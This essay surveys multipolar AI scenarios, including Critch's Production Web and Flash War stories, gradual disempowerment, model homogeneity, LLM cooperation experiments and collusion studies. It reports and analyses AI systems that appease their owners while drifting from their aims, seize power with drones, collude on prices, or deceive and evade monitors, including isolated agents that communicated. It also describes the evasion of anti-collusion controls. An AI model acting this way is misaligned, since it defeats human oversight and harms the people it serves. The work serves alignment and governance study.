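Computing power could also become more concentrated. American companies are building data centres that will each cost tens of billions of dollars and hold millions of chips. Epoch AI guesses that the lag between American and Chinese models has stayed fairly stable because the difference in computing power has. If so, the lag would grow while only one side could build on this scale, and distillation would only partly compensate.

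Much of the evidence on lags comes from models that developers have released or let outsiders test. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of open models' lag is probably too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected users, was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability according to Epoch AI, yet it does not appear among the leaders on the general index.

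Withheld models distort some comparisons more than others. If the leader keeps each new model private for three months before selling it, a four-month lag in release dates puts users of open models seven months behind what the leader has. A rival developer with the same lag is also seven months behind if it releases its models as soon as they are ready, but only four months behind if it also holds them back for three months. Anthropic's recovery in the spring of 2026 may partly reflect when it released its models, because it already had Mythos Preview in April, when its best model on the index was five months behind.

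## Stories of catastrophe without a dominant AI, and what they assume

If rivals stay within a few months of the leader, no single AI may get the chance to take over, but people could still lose control of the world. Several writers have described futures in which humanity dies out or becomes powerless while many comparable companies and AI systems keep competing. Andrew Critch's stories are the most detailed.

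### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch tells a slow story in three versions. Version 1a goes as follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into software that advises managers, who find that it can direct their staff without them.
2. Competition spreads the software to nearly every industry, and some firms replace even their chief executives.
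3. The most automated firms make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another. Once robot factories that can build almost anything join them, the production web needs nothing from outside.
4. One company in the web develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, machines replace nearly all the web's workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
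5. The web sells people a wealth of goods very cheaply. Its companies drop human-run banks, which are too slow, and pay one another in digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Courts can't find any harm, because competition law looks mainly at whether consumers get a good deal.
7. People finally realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and everybody depends on them. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until no human can survive.

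Each company aims, roughly, to maximise production in its own industry, and none sets out to kill anybody. Critch adds that the real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers trained early in the boom to produce good business results.

In version 1b, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. Coding software spreads first, firms use it to build automated negotiators, and a company in the web later builds the automated manager. After that, events are the same as in version 1a.

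Version 1c gives banks and governments a better chance. Some banks automate themselves and keep the web's business. Regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or lose importance. When citizens ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, and people die out as before.

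The versions differ in the order of automation and in how much regulators know. In every version, faster machines replace slower people, and anyone who resists this change loses ground to those who accept it. The common ending doesn't prove that the process is robust, since Critch chose the ending each time. Version 1c is the most useful of the three because it describes a specific way for well-informed regulators to fail, by competing with one another too.

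### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch calls what the three versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which is a process among many agents that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone might end up in front and choose the route.

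He also notes that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one member away from the restaurant. Similarly, changing the rules for a whole industry may be easier than forcing one company to keep its human managers, and it would achieve more, because a company forced to do so alone would lose its customers to rivals.

Critch expects a robust process to have a control loop, a mechanism that pushes a system back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with temperature. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure to produce. Suppose a steelmaker brings back human managers and its deliveries slow down. Customers move to automated steelmakers, which expand, and machines soon run as much of the industry as before. Someone who knows about this loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing which jobs will go first.

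The prediction depends on how strong the loop is. One reader of the post objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a firm that fires everybody. These frictions would delay the process, perhaps long enough for governments to respond, but they wouldn't reverse it unless they outweighed the gains from automation.

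Critch says his stories have two compatible explanations: many agents each contributed to the disaster, and competition gradually excluded people from control and then from existence. The first suggests giving every AI a strong aversion to pushing people aside, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary. He doesn't consider every RAAP (robust agent-agnostic process) harmful, and he supports a proposal for companies to compete at supplying good AI regulation.

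### The fast stories

The second part of Critch's post contains stories that unfold over minutes or months. In Flash War, two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation if attacked. In one version, retaliation is automatic, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, officers monitor the system and are under public orders to retaliate, and a false report leads to the same result. Critch says both versions share the process of deterring major threats with major threats. Better detectors would make such an accident less likely, but a false alarm is fatal only because both countries have threatened to retaliate.

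Who carries out the steps matters more here than Critch allows. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged his equipment's warning of an American missile attack to be false. An automatic system might have treated the warning as real.

In the other fast story, a Production Web forms within about a year. A company called CoinMart launches a digital currency and free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), programs that make deals and hold money without managers. Dozens exist by day 60. By day 90 many can predict how human institutions will behave, and some are doing their own AI research. They run anonymous news sites that leak true information, timed to make companies more willing to deal with them. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company.

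One rich DAO then hires about 100,000 carpenters and starts giving away 10,000 houses a day. Homeowners whose property loses value receive free cars and yachts, so few people object. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, sending armed drones to visit some of the leaders. Three DAOs begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors to avoid a war. People die out for the same reason as in the slow versions.

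Several DAOs seize power in this story, partly by threatening heads of state with drones, so it isn't quite a world in which nobody takes over. The three largest also strike a bargain, and people die partly because it doesn't include them.

### What other writers add

Bostrom's "mindless outsourcers" scenario, in which uploaded minds hand their functions to specialised modules, does not require a disobedient AI. An upload buys arithmetic from one supplier, language from another and decisions about its personal life from a third. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient and gradually lose out. In a related scenario, the workers stay conscious, but competition selects for those who do only dull, repetitive work.

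Bostrom separates two meanings of "outcompeted". People who value leisure and experience might lose everything and die out, or they might survive with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because others would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about the people already alive could reasonably disagree. Bostrom also accepts that minds organised like ours might be the most efficient, and he doesn't claim that either scenario will happen.

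Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, asks in *Ascended Economy?* (2016) how an economy could lose its connection to human purposes. He imagines a company that makes car batteries. The battery's inventor wants to improve the world, the workers support families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys a car containing the battery to take her child to football. Software and robots replace the inventor, workers and chief executive. An automated fund then becomes the company's owner, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone.

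Alexander then raises a good objection to his own story: human demand should still direct the whole economy. The first companies have to sell to people, later ones sell to those companies, and people own the shares at the bottom of every chain of investment. He can think of two accidents that might stop human demand from directing the economy. A steel company and a maker of mining robots might trade only with each other and expand forever. Or small errors might add up over many layers of companies. If each of a hundred layers passes on 99% of what people want, and nobody corrects the losses, only 37% gets through. An owner who could inspect the last layer directly would not have this problem, so it would arise only if people lost either the ability or the interest to check.

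Alexander also explains why regulators might struggle to stop some programs. A ride-sharing program could take payment in digital currency and offer part of it to anyone who supplied computing power. The program would have no office to raid, so a government could stop it only by arresting the drivers and passengers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. As AI replaces human labour and thought, this dependence weakens, and so do formal controls such as voting and consumer choice. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of the result, since they can be less responsive to their citizens.

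Losses in one area worsen losses in the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying, the resulting laws may favour more automation, and AI-made culture may persuade people that all this is normal. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They don't think making each AI obey its user would be enough, because the users would still be under pressure from the wider system.

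None of these stories is evidence that the world will be multipolar, because even a convincing one doesn't show whether one project will pull ahead first. Alexander himself expects superintelligence to "explode while still in the lab", before anyone can build an economy around it. Critch says factories that build factories may be more likely with many competitors than with one, but this claim about what competitors would do gives no reason to expect that there will be any.

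Gradual disempowerment does not require many powers either. A single government supported entirely by the output of its own AI systems could also stop needing its citizens. Kulveit complains in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that readers reduce the argument to a "multipolar scenario" and so miss its claims about states and culture.

### The exchange under Critch's post

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied to Critch that his companies fail because their management software doesn't do what its owners want. She saw this as misalignment of single systems, which researchers already study. She accepted that loyal AIs with different owners might harm one another, as fishing fleets do when each takes too much from a shared sea, but argued that the owners could ask their AIs to design ways to cooperate. She also suspected that loyal AIs would need a significant head start over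 disloyal ones.

Paul Christiano made a similar objection in more detail. He asked why a company loyal to its shareholders would want to maximise production. Competition may force companies to invest efficiently, but it doesn't determine what the owners do with the proceeds. People who trade with one another also produce a great deal, and most of it ends up as things people want. A loyal automated chief executive would tell the board what was going wrong. If oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for its owners as electricity for its factories.

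Another participant pointed out that companies today try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. A company can raise its share price while its factory pollutes the water its shareholders drink.

Critch answered that loyalty comes in degrees, and that tiny shortfalls matter when they accumulate. A system that is right 99.99% of the time will almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million decisions. He then described how a board might give up control to an automated chief executive. At first the board meets with it regularly and corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. It warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition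 law may forbid one.

Christiano replied that Critch was describing misalignment. An AI that keeps the board content from day to day while moving further from what its members really want is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. A loyal system would return its owners' property when asked, however fast it had been working.

This dispute is partly about the word "aligned" and partly about whether owners can have both speed and loyalty. Boards lose little by cancelling the meetings if their AI stays loyal without supervision. Critch's story assumes an AI that stays loyal only while people keep correcting it, so owners who do the correcting lose ground to competitors who don't. Today's systems are closer to that kind, since their developers find and fix faults after release.

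The two also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano thought it cost so little that competition would take an extremely long time to eliminate those who did it. In his example, most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, he said, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half.

The loss may be smaller still. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the owner keeps this fraction of the original share:

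*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

Here *G* is the factor by which the economy has grown, *s* is the owner's savings rate and *S* is the average rate. Christiano's figures give 69%, a loss of less than a third, while the owner becomes nearly 7,000 times richer. He added that taxes and wars move far more wealth than this.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run but thought that neglecting them early on could bring a real advantage. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency arises within A. It makes A more productive, but so gradually that the leaders of A and B never meet to restrain it. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can't control the group, and B allows a similar group of its own.

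Christiano asked why people who care only about power would grow faster than people who care about human welfare but invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way for the second group to gain influence would be to copy or invest in the first group's more efficient methods. Groups with simple, shared aims might also cooperate with one another more easily than the cultures they belong to do, much as Wei Dai expects AI systems with identical values to cooperate.

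This is the weakest part of Critch's case. Christiano observed that an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition would eliminate the companies that put the web's interests ahead of their own. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to lower the prices they charge each other if both would gain. They might, but loyal companies could make the same agreement, so it gives no advantage to those that neglect people.

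Carl Shulman argued that governments would intervene. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output of more than $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. If AI advisers were honest enough to warn leaders that they and everyone around them would die, a handful of governments could agree on limits and enforce them. He granted that this might fail if small firms or countries matched the great powers in AI or weapons before anyone could stop them.

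Another participant offered a version of Flash War in which well-meaning AIs that are bad at strategy persuade their governments to make hair-trigger threats. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over nuclear decisions to systems so poor at forecasting. The participant replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well in other fields, which is a believable mistake.

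Rohin Shah thought the story needed both disloyal AI and poor coordination, and that largely solving either problem would make it implausible. Critch agreed, but he wanted more researchers to work on cooperation, while Shah wanted more to work on alignment.

### Replies to *Gradual Disempowerment*

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues repeated much of this argument. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 reply, praises their point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive to last, but won't have to once AI does the work. However, it questions whether people in general would lose power if AI systems were loyal. The heads of states and AI companies would keep their power, so the danger would be that a few people controlled everything.

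A defender of the paper answered that this depends on what loyalty means. Humanity can still lose influence if AI systems do what their developers want. It would keep its influence if they did what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection, but few people mean anything that demanding when they call an AI aligned.

A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* makes the shareholder argument that if people own the companies that AI runs, most of the surplus will return to them. Other critics suggested that everybody could hold index funds, which own a small part of every large company, or that states could tax AI. These protections are sensible while owners can enforce their claims and states answer to voters, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states will keep answering to voters.

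Critics also expected people to ask their AI systems for advice and to change course when they heard about the danger. One sceptical answer was that an AI might tell its user that government needs massive reform and then decline to help, because its developers have trained it not to destabilise governments. Another was that AI companies already know about serious risks and continue anyway because they think somebody else would carry on if they stopped.

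*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises stories of gradual catastrophe for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while humans slowly lose power. The criticism is fair, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power stations and investors, and a society where most people have lost their wages may not keep these running. Unrest could give people a chance to change course, but it could also bring to power a government that uses AI against them.

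Legal scholars disagree about whether institutions would hold. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, argues that redistribution and politics can address disempowerment because people will keep the power to vote and regulate. This assumes that voting still works, which is part of the dispute. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) is less optimistic and warns that law and AI agents may gradually change together until people can no longer understand the legal system meant to protect them.

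There is little direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models in practice and looks for cases where this reduces their control over their own lives. It argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. This suggests a long stage in which some people gain influence while others lose it. Records of individual conversations can show whether users hand over their judgement, but not whether companies and states will stop needing people.

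*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a formal model to test the hope that property will protect people. According to the paper, rights to own property and make contracts keep people safe only while the AI gains more from trade than from breaking the rules. In the model, people are secure while the AI's dependence on them and the losses from a conflict together exceed the share of resources people need.

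Suppose people need 5% of all resources, and an AI that took them would lose 4% by giving up trade with people and another 3% in a fight. The AI does better to respect people's property, because it would lose 7% to gain 5%. Once it can do everything for itself, it would lose only the 3%, so it gains by taking the resources. The paper also rejects the reply that an AI with no need for people would leave them alone, because it might still want their land and energy. It accepts that laws would protect people if the laws still bound the AI after people had lost their leverage. In a world of many powers, that depends on whether the other powers would punish an AI that took people's property.

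### Taking away one assumption at a time

The Production Web story depends on six assumptions. It assumes that comparable companies compete with no enforcer above them, and that those that neglect human interests have an advantage. It also assumes that the companies fail to reach an agreement that all their owners would prefer, that governments can't or won't act, that ownership stops protecting people, and that the AI systems are not fully loyal.

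An enforcer would prevent the disaster if it wanted to protect people and could see what the companies were doing. Bostrom suggests that such an authority could tax outsourcing and subsidise the kinds of mind worth preserving. He thinks the task needs a singleton because a single country that tried it would lose ground to countries that didn't. Removing the competitors is not enough, because a monopoly run by a disloyal AI could still destroy the farmland.

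If neglecting people brought no advantage, careful companies would keep their share of the economy and competition would no longer cause the catastrophe. An accident or a disloyal AI could still kill everybody. Small advantages matter less than Critch suggests. In the formula for Christiano's savers, a company that grows 1% more slowly than the rest still has 91% of its original share after the economy has grown 10,000-fold. But if human supervision slows growth by a fifth, the share falls to 16%. Meetings that take hours could easily slow growth that much in a market where machines close deals in seconds.

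The story assumes that boards have no agreement to keep people in charge, and this is the assumption Critch most wants to change. If boards could make such an agreement and check that everyone was keeping it, the story would stop in its early stages. The agreement would have to include people's interests, though, because AI systems that can strike bargains may strike them at humanity's expense, as the three DAOs do when they divide the Earth.

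Capable governments would save people if they acted early. In version 1c they have plenty of information, but they wait until a shutdown would mean civil war. Shulman's argument makes it hard to believe that every major government would wait that long if its leaders knew their lives were at stake. The story is more plausible if the danger stays uncertain, or if the companies' low prices make action unpopular until it is too late.

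If owners instead keep control of their property, shareholders could order their companies to stop, or use their dividends to buy farmland and clean water. Extinction becomes much less likely, but companies could still ruin the atmosphere, because nobody owns it. People with no shares, land or savings would also depend on charity or tax-funded support once their labour had no value.

The story changes most if the AI systems are perfectly loyal. Each automated chief executive would then warn its owners, return their assets on request and help them negotiate with other owners. People could still die if the owners knowingly took that risk, or if a war between them escalated beyond their control. Shulman thought the United States and China might wreck the world in this way even with loyal advisers, though he considered it unlikely. Most of humanity could also lose its influence to the few people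 the AI systems obeyed.

Some of the six assumptions tend to hold or fail together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would give the wrong chance for the whole story. Disloyal AI could mislead the officials who should regulate it, hide assets from their owners and break agreements between boards. An industry that had escaped regulation would also have less reason to make its systems loyal to anyone except its customers.

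## When many AI systems act as one

Most of Critch's stories depend on the companies' AI systems remaining rivals, because competition causes the harm. If the systems act together instead, a world with thousands of them and hundreds of owners may contain only one power. This could happen because the systems are alike, agree to merge, or collude.

### The conflict test

In an online discussion of AI takeoff, one participant called a world multipolar if its AI systems had noticeably different values. Another replied that people care about polarity mainly because they worry about conflict, so a group of systems should count as several powers only if serious conflict among them is possible. The second participant thought this test favoured a unipolar forecast, but agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely if different values were enough to make a world multipolar.

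The test explains why the United States usually counts as one power even though its 330 million people disagree about many things, and why it counted as two in 1861. "Possible" has to mean that the parties are able to fight, even if they are unlikely to. The United States and the Soviet Union were clearly two powers, although they avoided direct war partly because each feared the other.

Copies of one model are a single power if they share a goal that doesn't depend on which copy holds it, such as curing malaria. But a copy working to make Alice rich has a different goal from an identical copy working to make Bob rich. The two could become separate powers if Alice and Bob ran them on their own computers and nobody, including the developer, could stop either copy.

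Rival models trained on similar data will usually belong to separate powers, because similar training doesn't determine whom they obey. Two countries could fight a war with nearly identical models, just as armies have fought with the same rifles. Models from the same country may also behave differently. *Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that the cooperative behaviour of leading Chinese models differs between laboratories.

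Whether AI systems that have signed an agreement count as one power depends on enforcement. Ten systems that can each break a treaty without losing much are still ten powers. They become one power if an enforcer can defeat any violator, although their goals may still differ.

### Systems that are alike

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes homogeneous takeoffs, in which the AI systems are very similar, from heterogeneous takeoffs, in which developers have trained them in very different ways. He is most interested in whether the systems are equally well aligned, so that either all or none of them try to do what people want. Homogeneity is separate from polarity, and he finds it quite plausible that many organisations will use AI in a slow, multipolar takeoff and that their systems will all be basically the same.

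Hubinger expects homogeneity mainly because of cost. Training an advanced system will cost far more than running it, so most organisations will buy or rent a copy. A government that distrusts a foreign system may train its own, but it will probably use a method that has already worked, because a failed training run would be so expensive. Developers will also use the first system to help build later ones, which may inherit its alignment. If he is right, either all the systems will be loyal or none will, so people are unlikely to have loyal AI systems to help them against disloyal ones.

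One critic objected that companies may start with the same algorithms but train them further on different data for different jobs, and that this training could affect alignment. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, further training mostly determines which task it does, without changing its underlying aims. The critic also pointed out that people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate.

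Researchers have mostly measured how alike models are by comparing their mistakes, since two good models will agree on many right answers anyway. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

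*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula for averaging correlated answers, three forecasters this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Correlated errors also make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

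These figures can exaggerate how alike the models are. If a question has one tempting wrong answer, even independent models will often choose it, so 33% is too low a baseline. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any such measurement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions researchers include.

A similar dispute concerns open-ended writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models gave very similar answers to such requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that the study had compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally differ more. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of pairs still passed the original threshold for similarity. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three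 times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

Similar mistakes are not evidence of a common purpose. Two trading programs that misread the same news may both sell and ruin their owners without working together. But correlated mistakes do weaken the checks between powers. According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a shared failure can look exactly like genuine agreement. If ten countries use similar models to watch for cyberattacks, all ten may miss the same attack, even though they remain separate powers.

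But similarity can make deliberate coordination easier. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people to name things such as a city or colour. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others tried to match an unseen partner, or to differ from one, without communicating. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

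| Aim | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Agreement rose by 14 to 17 percentage points in every column when the goal was to match. The models' advantage over people therefore came mainly from their existing similarity, which hurt them when they needed to differ.

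### Cooperation between similar players

Players who both want to match each other's choice have no conflict of interest, unlike those in the prisoner's dilemma. In one version of that game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

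In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They first told each model how similar the other player was to it, using scores from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and collected ten decisions from each model at each score.

When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time. When the instructions gave a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. The oldest model, GPT-4o, mixed the two choices throughout.

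The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own interests. Some models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. With the payoffs above, cooperating and defecting are each worth 1.5 when that chance is 75%, so cooperating is the better choice only at higher scores. AI systems with different goals might therefore cooperate because they believe they think alike. The belief need not be accurate, since Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, which makes the result less worrying for a world of many powers.

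Binding arrangements may work more reliably. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games of this general kind. Without help, the models defected throughout. The most effective remedies were contracts that let players pay one another for cooperating and mediators that could make decisions for them. Repeated play worked much less well when players kept changing partners.

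### Merging goals

Instead of making contracts with each other, AI systems might merge into a single agent. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares this choice to the one two companies face when they want to cooperate. Merging saves companies some of the costs of trading with each other but adds to the internal costs that limit the size of firms. Dai suggests that merging might suit AIs much better than companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined goals.

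A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it. If two AIs have utility functions *U₁* and *U₂*, their successor could maximise

*wU₁* + (1 − *w*)*U₂*,

where *w* is the weight on the first AI's goals. Suppose two equally strong AIs are competing for 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 20 units and give the winner the rest. Each can expect 40 units on average from fighting. If the two goals have the same diminishing returns, a successor that weights them equally will spend 50 units on each, so both AIs do better by merging.

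Robin Hanson had hoped that the laws robots used to keep peace among themselves would also protect people's property. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that merged would no longer need such laws, so people could not count on those laws for protection. Dai also thinks that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not merge with one that doesn't, so developers who kept their systems under control might put those systems at a disadvantage.

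Current AI systems cannot merge in this way because they have no explicit utility functions to add together. Developers can average the parameters of some models, but this combines the models' skills without settling any dispute between their owners. The two sides would also have to agree on *w*, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength or threaten damage if it got too little. If the ability to merge develops gradually, AIs may make better bargains than people do for a long time before they can become one agent.

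### Collusion and how to prevent it

AI systems collude when they cooperate against people who rely on them to compete or to check one another. They can do this explicitly, by exchanging messages, or tacitly, by responding to one another's behaviour. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating or being told to coordinate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) attributes such behaviour partly to fear of retaliation, since an agent that cuts its price may expect its rivals to cut theirs.

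In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), similar agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices high, and differences between agents generally weakened this effect. But a difference in model size could strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Such a price cartel harms customers, but it is not one power, because its members still serve rival companies and can fight over everything else.

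Collusion to deceive people would be more dangerous. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts part of his 2019 report, Eric Drexler argues that people can prevent it even if they can't trust any individual system. Collusion is harder when there are many different systems that have opposing tasks, communicate little and don't deal with one another repeatedly, especially if one defector can ruin the plan. Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to prefer such arrangements anyway, since they can get better answers by having varied systems compete to propose plans and find faults.

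A varied group of AI critics can be much more likely to expose a false answer than a group of copies. Suppose ten critics examine a false answer, and each independently has a 30% chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is 0.7 to the power of 10, or about 3%. If the critics are copies that always make the same decision, that chance is 70%. When the copies fail to expose the answer, the person who asked the question gets no warning, whether the copies are colluding or share a blind spot.

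A common reply to Drexler is that twenty systems much cleverer than people would find a way to cooperate if it benefited them all, perhaps by predicting one another's reasoning. Drexler answered that dismissing such a promising approach would require something like a theorem. The objection applies more strongly to systems with lasting goals of their own than to the bounded services he has in mind.

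His proposal is also easier to apply inside one organisation than across the world. An organisation can choose different models and limit what they send one another, but nobody has that control over a market where agents from many companies exchange messages and remember past dealings. The limits can fail even within an organisation. In August 2026 METR reported that many of one developer's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated and worked together.

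### Could separate powers unite later?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers how the powers in a multipolar world could form a singleton by treaty after advanced AI arrives. A treaty could prevent arms races and let the powers test new AI designs without rushing. A power satisfied with a modest share of the future would also have reason to prefer a guaranteed share to a contest in which it might lose everything.

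Verification is a major obstacle to treaties. Two nuclear powers might both be better off without their bombs, but each may fear that the other will hide some. Inspectors cost money and could steal secrets. Bostrom is unsure whether advanced technology would make inspection easier overall, because it would also provide new ways to hide. Digital minds could design a weapon and leave little physical trace. Lie detectors might help, but a leader could order subordinates to cheat and then erase her own memory of the order. States might respond by regularly testing officials for any intention to break present or future treaties.

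AIs might try to build trust by showing one another their code. Each would still have to confirm that the code it was shown was the code actually running, and that no second system was operating elsewhere.

Powers that distrust each other's systems could build a new one together. In one proposal, two AIs agree on a design, build the joint AI at a site that both monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it and then shut themselves down. If each transfers 1% at a time, neither can gain much by cheating at any one step. But this safeguard covers only resources that both can count, so a power could keep a hidden data centre. They would also need to know how to make an AI that reliably pursues the agreed goals, or they might hand everything to a system that serves neither.

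Bostrom adds that powers might fail to agree on how to divide the gains even if they could enforce a treaty. Agreement is harder when their relative strength is changing. Suppose two powers are equal today, but one doubles its strength every four months and the other every five. In 20 months the faster one will be twice as strong. The slower power would like an equal split now, while the faster one has a reason to wait or demand more than half. They could settle on unequal shares if they agreed about future growth, but if each expects to be the faster one, they may not find a division that both will accept.

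## How many people or groups control the systems

Very few people may control the AI systems even if the systems never merge or collude. The number of different systems can vary separately from the number of people or groups who control them, which gives four combinations of few or many systems with few or many controllers.

| | Many principals | One principal or a few |
|---|---|---|
| Many different systems | Thousands of hospitals, firms and ministries each run their own model on their own computers | A government runs separate models for its army, police and tax office, and one leader commands them all |
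| One model | A developer rents copies of its model to 50,000 customers | A developer keeps every copy of its best model for its own research |

Control could become concentrated more easily in the bottom row, where a developer could take back every copy by ending its contracts. If thousands of organisations had their own models and computers, a would-be ruler would have to buy them out, outlaw their systems or seize them one by one.

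### Using, owning and switching off

Control of an AI system can mean using it, owning its weights, owning the computers it runs on, or being able to switch it off. For example, a developer with 50,000 customers might run its model in data centres that belong to three other companies, all in one country.

| Kind of control | Who has it | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | The customers | 50,000 |
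| Owning the weights | The developer | 1 |
| Owning the computers | The data-centre companies | 3 |
| Switching off every copy | The developer and the country's government | 2 |

Customers choose the tasks, but only within the developer's rules and until their contracts end. The developer can retrain the model or redirect every copy, but it needs somebody's computers to run them. Each data-centre company can stop the copies in its own buildings, but it can't use them for its own purposes unless it steals the weights. The government can order a shutdown but can't direct the copies. So one party can direct all the copies, and four others can obstruct it.

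These vetoes make it harder for the developer to seize power with the model, because the other four would have to help or fail to notice. The vetoes also give each customer more ways to lose the service.

The owner of the weights and the owner of the computers can even be rivals. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, a French news report from December 2026, Anthropic reportedly pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres. SpaceX also develops Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude.

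### OpenAI and Cursor

A dispute in 2026 tested how much power a supplier has over a firm that builds on its models. Cursor is a coding tool that offers models from several developers. SpaceX, which already owned the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* said OpenAI intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would provide no new ones before then. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service.

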